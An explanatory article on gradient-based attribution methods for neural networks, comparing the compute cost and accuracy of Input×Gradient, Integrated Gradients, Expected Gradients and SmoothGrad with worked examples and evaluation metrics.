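# One backward pass or many: the cost and accuracy of gradient-based explanations of neural networks

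## What one backward pass computes and what it costs

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, using millions or billions of numbers (its weights) that training has set. An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture and returns one score per class, such as "albatross" or "fireboat". A language model takes a text and returns a score for each word that might come next. An attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of the input, or each inner part of the network, contributed to one such output. For a picture, the parts are usually pixels, and researchers draw the attribution as a heat map over the image.

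Saying that a feature contributed to an output requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that when people blame an event on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without that cause. They therefore define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image for an image classifier or a vector of zeros for a text model. Even with a baseline, infinitely many sets of scores would fit, because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, there are as many unknown scores as features and only one output to divide among them. This is partly why so many methods exist.

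### One sweep from the output back to the inputs

A forward pass runs the network once from input to output. The gradient of the output contains one number for each input feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. A backward pass computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input.

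*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes ln 2 = 0.693, 2 × 5 = 10 and sin 5 = −0.959, and combines them into y = 11.652. The backward pass starts from the derivative of y with respect to itself, which is 1. The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm (slope 1/2) and the product (slope 5), so the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through the product (slope 2) and the sine term (slope −cos 5, or about −0.28), so the derivative with respect to x₂ is about 1.72. One backward pass gives both derivatives, and one would still be enough for a million inputs, because the pass computes the sensitivity of y to each intermediate result only once and reuses it for every input that feeds into that result.

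Applying the chain rule forward, from one input towards the output, gives the derivative for that input alone, so n inputs take n runs. Nudging each input and measuring the change in the output takes n + 1 evaluations of the function and gives only approximate derivatives. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, states the general result, known as the cheap gradient principle, that computing the whole gradient takes as much computation as evaluating the function, up to an absolute constant factor. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, that constant is below 6 and typically 2 to 3. In that paper's timing test on a function of 50 variables, nudging took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the function, the forward chain rule 7.7 times, and the backward sweep 1.96 times.

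Feature ablation, the obvious alternative to a gradient, replaces features with their baseline values one at a time and reruns the network after each change. It takes one forward pass per feature, while the simplest gradient methods take a single forward and backward pass, according to the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* for Captum, a widely used software library. Ablating every pixel of a 224 × 224 image therefore takes 50,176 forward passes. In practice people cover a patch of pixels at a time (occlusion), which takes fewer passes but still many more than a gradient method. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured an average of 11 seconds per image for occlusion and 22 milliseconds for Input×Gradient, a gradient method, across eight image classifiers.

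Input×Gradient is the plainest attribution that one backward pass can supply. It multiplies each input value by the output's gradient with respect to it:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The reasoning behind multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, then the gradient with respect to xᵢ is the coefficient wᵢ, and wᵢxᵢ is what feature i adds to the total compared with a value of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the same product as a reasonable starting point for deep networks. Because a deep network is not linear, using the product there assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way to zero. Ablation doesn't need this assumption, since it sets the feature to its baseline and measures the change in the output. The gradient takes less compute because it measures only the effect of tiny changes.

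### Arithmetic, waiting time and memory

In training, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Nearly all the work in a network is matrix multiplication, and each multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. Training needs the weight gradients to adjust the weights, but attribution doesn't change the weights, so it can skip those gradients. *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) describes the same split for the convolution layers of image networks.

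*The dark side of the forces* (2024) calculates how much compute the input gradient takes on its own. It studies networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms, where the force on each atom is an input gradient, so the calculation is the same as in attribution. In a plain stack of layers, the input gradient takes about as much compute as one forward pass. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it takes between one and two forward passes' worth, because the attention mechanism multiplies pairs of computed quantities and both need a gradient.

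How far above one depends mostly on the length of the text. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, count the multiplication work in one transformer layer, for b texts of s tokens (words or pieces of words) and a layer width of h:

| Computation | Work per layer |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | sbh(24h + 4s) |
| Input gradient | sbh(24h + 8s) |
| Weight gradient | sbh(24h) |

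For one of their test models, with a width of 4,096 and a text of 1,024 tokens, the input gradient takes only 4% more work than the forward pass. At 100,000 tokens, the same formulas give 80% more. Measured times fall in the expected range. *The dark side of the forces* reports that PET, a transformer for atomic systems, takes 0.026 milliseconds per atom to compute the energy alone and 0.072 to compute energy and forces together, so the backward pass took about 1.7 times as long as the forward pass.

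A step, meaning one forward and one backward pass, therefore takes roughly as much arithmetic as two forward passes, and closer to three on long texts. A method with fifty steps takes fifty times as much. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line from the baseline to the input, and its inventors estimate that this takes 20 to 300 steps.

Waiting time depends on more than the amount of arithmetic. When the steps of a method are independent, a graphics processor can run many of them in parallel. The arithmetic stays the same but the wait shrinks, sometimes to almost nothing if the network is small and would otherwise leave the processor half idle. Methods that optimise an image cannot run their steps in parallel within a single explanation, because each step starts from the result of the last. Timings in milliseconds are therefore a poor guide to how much computation a method needs.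 In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, took 20.9 milliseconds, while the gradient of the original image alone took 31.9, even though averaging several gradients cannot need less arithmetic than computing one. The single gradient was also slower than Input×Gradient, which is the same gradient with a multiplication added. Differences of ten milliseconds in such a table presumably reflect software overhead, so pass counts are the safer measure.

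Third, a backward pass needs more memory than a forward pass. In a plain forward pass, the computer can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs many of them again. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes this storage as the trade-off for the backward sweep's efficiency, and in the worst case it grows in proportion to the number of operations. Qi and colleagues calculate that a transformer layer with *a* attention heads stores sb(34h + 5as) bytes for the backward pass, where the second term grows with the square of the text's length. For their model with 6.2 billion weights, the total is about 9 gigabytes for one text of 1,024 tokens. That figure is for training. Attribution can use somewhat less, because passing a gradient back through a multiplication by fixed weights requires the weights but not the stored input.

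*AtMan* (2023), which proposes an explanation method for transformers that uses only forward passes, attributes the high memory use of gradient methods to the backward pass. Running steps in parallel uses even more memory, since each step stores its own results. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by storing the results of only some layers, say every tenth, and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. For layer 95, it starts again from the stored results of layer 90. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), this cuts the number of layers whose results are stored to about the square root of the total, but adds one forward pass. A step then takes about as much compute as three forward passes instead of two, still far less than fifty thousand.

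### Saturation and noise

The cheapness would settle the question if the single gradient were reliable. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one input that shows why it is not. Its only ingredient besides subtraction is the ReLU, the most common non-linear operation in neural networks, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In the backward pass a ReLU acts as a gate: it passes the signal if its input was positive and blocks it if not. The network is

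f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with baseline 0 and input 2. At the baseline the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so f(0) = 0. As x grows the output rises in step with it until x = 1, where it reaches 1 and stays there. At the input, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so f(2) = 1. The feature plainly mattered, since moving it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1 and there is nothing else in the network to credit. Yet the gate is shut at x = 2, the gradient is 0, and Input×Gradient gives 2 × 0 = 0.

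This is called saturation. The output is flat around the input, so the gradient is near zero even though the feature was important. A classifier that gives its answer a very high probability is often in this state, because the input contains more evidence than the answer requires and a small change to any one piece makes no difference. Sundararajan and colleagues report that in practice this produces heat maps that put weight on irrelevant features, and they give an image of a fireboat as an example.

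Ablation gets this example right with one extra forward pass, since setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. But even with one pass per feature, ablation gives the wrong answer when features are redundant. Suppose the input is split in two, so that f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and both features equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough by itself. Ablation then scores both features at zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0.

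The second defect of a single gradient is noise, which the one-input network also shows. At x = 0.99 the gate is open, the gradient is 1, and Input×Gradient gives 0.99. At x = 1.01 the gate is shut and Input×Gradient gives 0, although the output has changed by only 0.01. A ReLU network consists of many straight pieces joined at kinks, and the gradient jumps at every kink. With enough gates, an imperceptible change to an image flips some of them, so the gradient for a single pixel can swing widely while the class score barely changes, which produces speckle on a heat map.

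Kinks may not fully explain the instability. Wang and colleagues relay a hypothesis from Kim and colleagues (2019) that irrelevant features, such as background texture, also push some units above zero, which lets gradient flow back through them to pixels unrelated to the class. Nishankar and colleagues measured the instability by changing images slightly and recording how much each heat map changed. On their eight classifiers, Input×Gradient's instability score was between 2.2 and 4.7 times SmoothGrad's.

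### How to tell a good attribution from a bad one

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so researchers test for properties that a correct attribution should have. The usual tests measure different things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compared a range of these tests on eight datasets and concluded that they seem to capture different underlying properties. Some tests measure faithfulness, which is how well the scores predict what the model does when its input or inner parts change, but tests of localisation and stability, strictly speaking, do not measure this.

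Completeness is the simplest. The scores should add up to the output at the input x minus the output at the baseline x′:

Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

In the one-input network, this requirement means the attribution must be 1, but Input×Gradient gives 0. For an image with fifty thousand pixels, the requirement fixes only the sum of the attributions, so a method that assigned the entire sum to the top left corner of every image would satisfy it.

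Infidelity asks for much more. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, subtract a random change I from the input and compare the drop in output that the scores predict with the drop that occurs:

Infidelity = E[ (I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here Φ holds the scores per unit of input (for instance, the gradient before it is multiplied by the input), I · Φ is the predicted drop, and E is the average over many random changes. Lower is better. In the one-input network, a change of I = 2 goes right back to the baseline. The gradient predicts no drop, but the real drop is 1, so the infidelity is 1. A score of ½ per unit would bring it to 0. With I = 0.1, the output does not change between 2 and 1.9, so the gradient gets a perfect 0 and the score of ½ does not. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient is the best possible explanation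 when the changes are vanishingly small and made to single features, and that ablation is the best when the changes remove one feature at a time. An infidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which changes were used to compute it.

Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the scores. Deletion removes pixels from the image, highest score first, and tracks the score of the class; insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and puts the pixels back in the same order. The usual summary is the average height of the curve over L stages:

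Deletion = (1/L) Σₖ f(x without its k top-scored pixels)

Insertion = (1/L) Σₖ f(blank image plus the k top-scored pixels of x)

A good attribution makes the class score drop sharply early in deletion and rise sharply early in insertion, so low deletion scores and high insertion scores are better. *RISE* (2018), which introduced a method based on random masks, describes the procedure for both curves. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives a rough interpretation in which a deletion score of 0.27 on a picture of an albatross means that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier's score for the bird collapses.

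A photograph with many blacked-out pixels resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall for that reason alone, however good the attribution is. Gevaert and colleagues limit this problem by removing at most 15% of the pixels. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that the deletion curve favours sharp heat maps, while the insertion curve favours spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the early stages of deletion stay close to the real image.

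Localisation compares the heat map with the place where a person would say the object is. The pointing game counts the share of images on which the single highest-scored pixel falls inside a box around the object. The energy-based version measures how much of the total score lies on the object itself:

Localisation = Σ |aᵢ| over the object's pixels ÷ Σ |aᵢ| over all pixels

The choice between the pointing game and the energy measure matters. In the images that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes were so large that a random pixel would land inside one 59% of the time, whereas a random map would put only 18% of its energy on the object. Grad-CAM, a one-pass method that weights a network's late feature maps by their gradients, scored a perfect 1.00 at the pointing game on one transformer and 0.51 on the energy measure. A map can also score high without being faithful to the network, since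 a classifier may well rely on the object's surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of a butterfly in which the leaf also received weight. If the network did use the leaf, a map confined to the butterfly would look better but wrongly omit the leaf.

Stability is the property that gradient noise destroys. The usual measure, also from Yeh and colleagues, is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a small radius r of the input:

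Max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

In practice, one tries a handful of random neighbours and takes the largest change in the explanation, so the test requires several runs of the explanation method. Lower scores are better, but a heat map that never changes scores a perfect zero. So does the gradient of the one-input network at x = 2 for any radius below 1, because it is 0 throughout that range and therefore uninformative. Stability is useful only if the explanation is also faithful. The two need not conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that a moderate amount of smoothing lowered both max-sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments.

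## Averaging gradients along a straight line (Integrated Gradients)

The single gradient fails in the one-input network because it measures the slope only at x = 2, after the output has stopped rising. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and averages. It then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

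IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the points on the line are copies of the image at increasing brightness. The xᵢ can be pixels, the numbers that encode a word, or activations inside the network. If the baseline is zero, replacing the average gradient with the gradient at α = 1 gives Input×Gradient.

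In the one-input network, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. Integrated Gradients also correctly scores the redundant pair that ablation got wrong, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with both features at 1. The ReLU is active until both features reach ½, so each gets a score of ½.

### Why the scores add up

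Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at the point a fraction α along the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

The fundamental theorem states that the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the Integrated Gradients scores, so

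Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The same argument holds for any smooth path between the two points, so Integrated Gradients is one of a family of path methods.

Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that f is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak to guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase is continuous and has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 even though the function rises from 0 to 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, which covers common networks, provided that f has a gradient at almost every point of the path itself. This last condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which lies entirely on the function's kink, so the scores are undefined.

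### The axioms and the uniqueness claims

Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed further axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however their layers are arranged.
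- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Input×Gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, as the one-input network shows. Integrated Gradients satisfies all five axioms. The 2017 paper also argued that it is essentially the only option, based on two claims that are false as stated but that later work has repaired. The first is that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

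The claim about path methods relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. In that setting, the cost never falls when a participant demands more, and nobody's share is negative. Neither condition holds for neural networks, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, observe, and without them a path may double back. Take f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (0.5, 1), and a path that raises x₁ to 1, then raises x₂ to 1, then lowers x₁ to 0.5. On the first leg x₂ is 0, so x₁ gets nothing. The second leg gives 1 to x₂, and the third takes 0.5 away from x₁. The scores of −0.5 and 1 add up to the correct 0.5, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. (The straight line gives each feature 0.25.)

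Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. They prove that the only methods left follow a path along which no feature reverses direction, or average over several such paths.

The symmetry claim has a different gap, because the axiom only covers cases where the two features start equal and end equal. One such case is f = x₁x₂ with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas show that the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it, so a path that bows to one side gives unequal scores to two features with identical roles. But they also construct a rule that takes the straight line in such cases and a curve in all others, and this rule satisfies the axiom. They admit that it is artificial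 and see no reason to give up the straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), however, proves that symmetry also holds for its own path, which bends depending on the network.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes the gap by requiring that scores stay the same when units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline, and symmetry makes it straight. The paper also gives three other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies, none of which assumes a path. One, for smooth functions, combines completeness, linearity and dummy with the requirement that if one feature's slope is everywhere at least as large as another's, its score per unit of change must be at least as large too.

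An alternative from the same literature, the Shapley value, switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the resulting changes over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Their stronger argument is that the Shapley value takes far more computation. A single order takes as many network runs as there are features, which is 10,000 for an image of 100 × 100 pixels, and there are far too many orders to run them all. The axioms also don't directly concern faithfulness, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

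### From an integral to a sum

Calculating the integral exactly requires knowing the gradient at every point on the line. This is possible for a ReLU network because the line crosses a finite number of straight pieces, and the gradient is constant on each. The integral is the sum of these gradients, each weighted by the length of its piece. The algorithm in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) follows the line through the network layer by layer, marks every point where a gate flips, and takes one gradient between each pair of neighbouring marks. For three classifiers of small images, this took an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 gradients per image. The method does not work for networks with attention or layer normalisation (an operation that rescales a layer's values), because these operations are not made of straight pieces (Swain and Singhi,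 2024, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*).

In practice, then, people replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

The formula divides the line into m equal intervals and takes the gradient at the far end of each, so it is a right-endpoint sum. Each term is one step and requires its own gradient, which accounts for all the extra computation.

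In the one-input network with m = 4, the points are x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the last two. At x = 1 the function has a kink, so the gradient is undefined, and software usually uses 0. The score is therefore 2 × ¼ × 1 = 0.5, half the true value. For any even m, the score is 1 − 2/m.

The midpoint rule, which takes the gradient in the middle of each interval, seems far better. With m = 4, the points are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, two of them have a gradient of 1, and the score is exactly 1. The same happens for every even m, but only because the kink lies exactly halfway along the line, where two intervals meet. No interval contains the kink, so the gradient is constant within each one. If the input is 3 instead of 2, the true score is still 1, but the kink is now a third of the way along and falls inside an interval:

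| Steps | Right-endpoint, input 2 | Midpoint, input 2 | Midpoint, input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 |

A real network has thousands of kinks along the line, and nobody knows in advance where they are, so one cannot count on this kind of luck with any rule.

### How many steps people use

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%. They recommend adding up the scores, comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′), and increasing m if the two don't match. With an even number of steps, the one-input network needs 40 to pass this test. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

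Later measurements suggest that the lower end of these ranges is optimistic. Swain and Singhi measured the gap between the two totals for InceptionV3, a widely used image classifier, on about 40,000 images. The average gap was 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128, still above the 5% target. For language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps and settled on 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. Each step takes roughly as much arithmetic as two forward passes, so explaining one output with 500 steps takes about as much as 1,000 forward passes.

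Library defaults are much lower. Captum's Integrated Gradients function takes 50 steps by default and places them by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a more refined rule than even spacing. Anyone who keeps the default with a large model should at least check the completeness gap.

### What a small completeness gap can hide

Passing the completeness check does not prove that the individual scores are right, because the check tests only their sum, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Let h(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) be the one-input network again, and let f = h(x₁) − h(x₂), with both inputs at 2 and both baselines at 0. The true scores are 1 and −1. With a single step at the input, both gradients are 0, so both scores are 0. Their sum equals f(x) − f(x′), which is also 0, so the check passes with zero error even though both scores are wrong.

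In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap equals the numerical error of the summed integral. Swain and Singhi describe the gap as a lower bound on the total error of the individual scores. A large gap therefore shows that the scores are inaccurate, but a small gap is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

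Sotoudeh and Thakur had the exact scores, so they could measure how much error the check misses. For each image, they followed the 2017 paper's recommendation and raised the number of steps until the scores approximately added up. The individual scores were still off by an average of 25%, 24% and 45% on the three classifiers. Getting them reliably within 5% of the exact values took an average of 137, 150 and 269 steps, excluding images that needed more than 1,000.

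Part of the explanation may be that much of the line contributes little to the total but a lot to the individual scores. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the line at the point where the output has completed 90% of its rise. On Inception-v3 this point is, on average, 28% of the way along, so the remaining 72% of the line adds only 10% of the total. Yet the scores from that second part, measured by their overall magnitude, were about 2.5 times as large as those from the first. Large positive and negative scores must therefore cancel in the total, and errors in them can cancel too.

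### Getting by with fewer steps

The easiest way to reduce the number of gradients needed is to use a better summation rule. The trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval. Neighbouring intervals share an end, so it needs only one more gradient than the right-endpoint sum. In the one-input network, it halves the error for even m, from 2/m to 1/m. On Sotoudeh and Thakur's classifiers, it reached the same accuracy with 20 to 40% fewer steps per image on average, although it did worse than the simpler sums on some images.

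Gauss–Legendre quadrature can do much better if the gradient varies smoothly. With m points, it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. Feng and colleagues used this property by designing a network for graphs (such as molecules) that contains only polynomial operations. With four blocks, the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree at most 15, so eight steps are enough, and the measured completeness gap did fall to rounding error at that point. Accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than a standard network's on four datasets and slightly higher on the fifth. The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with ReLUs or attention, and the quadrature loses most of its advantage where the gradient jumps.

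Another option is to space the steps unevenly. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) give an example image for which InceptionV3's probability for the correct class reaches 0.83 a quarter of the way along the line and ends at 0.89. With even spacing, three quarters of the steps cover that last increase of 0.06. Their method divides the line into a few intervals, runs a forward pass at each boundary, and gives each interval a number of steps proportional to the square root of the change in probability across it. They use the square root because making the number proportional to the change itself left almost no steps for intervals where the probability barely changed. For the same completeness gap, the method ran 2.6 to 3.6 times as fast as even spacing, and the extra forward passes took 0.2 to 3.2% of the time.

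Swain and Singhi choose the points once per model instead of once per image. They use 200 images to find where along the line the gradients change fastest, and reuse that spacing for every other image. This reduced the gap from 71% to 40% at 16 steps and from 37% to 22% at 32. At 128 steps it made almost no difference (6.6% against 6.5%).

Both speed-ups rely on the completeness gap to measure accuracy. This is a weakness, especially for a method that takes few steps where the output is flat, because individual scores can be large there and cancel in the total. Swain and Singhi also report better insertion scores, so the improvement isn't confined to the total. However, *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), whose modified method concentrates steps where the output changes, found that doing this made little difference to ordinary Integrated Gradients.

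Miglani and colleagues go further and drop the flat part altogether. Their variant, Left IG, stops where the output has completed 90% of its rise, so the scores add up to 90% of f(x) − f(x′). They tested faithfulness with two deletion curves, one starting from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom, and measured the area between them, where a larger area is better:

| Classifier | Share of the line used | Area, full line | Area, Left IG |
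|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 0.249 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 0.128 | 0.142 |

Left IG was also more stable under small changes to the image on all three classifiers. Miglani and colleagues aimed to improve scores rather than speed, and didn't report timings. But at the same spacing, Left IG would need only about 56 of their 200 steps on Inception-v3 and 98 on VGG-19, plus a few forward passes to find the stopping point. Few changes to Integrated Gradients both reduce computation and improve measured accuracy. However, Left IG computes a different quantity, and no axiom supports the choice of a 90% threshold.

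### The choice of baseline

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. In the one-input network, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the score from 1 to 0, since the output is already 1 at the new baseline. This difference is not a numerical error, because each score measures the change in output from a different baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and whose output is close to zero. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because someone can alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly so that its "elephant" score is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attribution would partly describe the microscope. For images, they accept either a black image or random noise, though black may give cleaner edges. For text, they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) with zeros. No real word has that embedding,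 but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zeros can reasonably represent an unimportant word.

With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem if the network is recognising a blackbird. One fix is to average the scores from a black baseline and a white one, which doubles the number of steps. More generally, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) recommends averaging over baselines drawn from a distribution, so that no single baseline dominates the result.

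Using k baselines with m steps each requires k × m gradient evaluations. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to language models, used 128 baselines in one calculation, with 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Using 2,048 steps for every baseline would have required 262,144.

### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients avoids the multiplication by drawing the baseline and the position on the line at random together. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced it, and the score is an average over both draws:

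EGᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

Here x′ is usually a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A black pixel can now get a non-zero score, because most of the baselines are not black at that point. Each draw takes one step, so the user can stop after any number of draws, even one. Captum includes a similar method called GradientSHAP, which also adds noise to the input before each draw.

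A single draw takes about as much compute as Input×Gradient and is correct on average, as Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, but it may be far off in any one case. In the one-input network with the baseline fixed at 0, a draw gives a score of 2 if α is below ½ and 0 otherwise. These scores average to the correct value of 1, but no single draw gives it. Completeness also holds only on average, with the mean output over all baselines in place of f(x′), so the usual check is of little use after one draw.

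The error shrinks slowly with more draws. In this example, the typical error after n draws is 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 draws, compared with 0.02 for 100 evenly spaced steps. Halving the random-draw error to 0.05 takes 400 draws. Random draws are therefore a poor way to compute the scores for one baseline, and they make sense only when the aim is to cover many baselines. In that case, according to Michiels and colleagues, one point per baseline works well, so it is better to use extra draws for new baselines than for more points along the same line.

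The noise matters less in training, because errors from single draws can average out over many updates. Some researchers add a penalty that steers a network towards attributions they consider sensible, which requires an attribution for every training example at every update. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* reports that using single draws made such training about ten times as efficient as earlier approaches. More draws take more time and memory. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports 1.12 seconds per update and 14.6 gigabytes of memory for training ResNet-50 with 32 reference samples per example. Its own one-pass method, which gives exact scores for networks without bias terms, took 0.0086 seconds and 4.2 gigabytes.

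Averaging over baselines takes more computation, but it is less clear whether it makes explanations more accurate. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, a one-pass method that also uses a baseline, with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's scores over several baselines. DeepSHAP was not necessarily better, depending on the dataset.

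## Averaging gradients over noisy copies (SmoothGrad)

Integrated Gradients takes its steps along a line to a distant baseline, mainly to get around saturation. SmoothGrad takes them in a cloud around the input and targets the other defect of a single gradient, noise. It adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient there, repeats this n times with fresh noise, and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n

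Each εₖ contains an independent Gaussian random number for every pixel, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The method needs no baseline. Every noisy copy takes one step.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a single image gradually, by too little for a person to see, and plotted the derivative for one pixel along the way. The classifier kept giving the right answer, but the derivative swung widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They therefore reasoned that a local average should be more meaningful than the value at any one point. They recommend a noise level σ of 10 to 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change in the heat maps beyond 50 samples.

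SmoothGrad's developers inspected 200 random images and judged by eye that its highlights fell on the object more consistently than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They also checked whether, in a picture of two objects, the maps for the two classes differed. Display choices affect such comparisons. For ImageNet photographs, they showed absolute values and capped the most extreme ones, because otherwise a map can come out almost black. They left open the possibility that the speckle appears because the network does rely on scattered pixels.

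### The slope of a blurred model

With enough samples, the average settles at the expected gradient over all possible noise. The noise has the same distribution wherever the input is, so averaging and differentiating can trade places:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = ∇f_σ(x)

Here f_σ(x) is the model's average output over noisy copies of x, which is f blurred with a Gaussian. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives a proof for models with bounded output. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of f_σ, a slightly different model from f.

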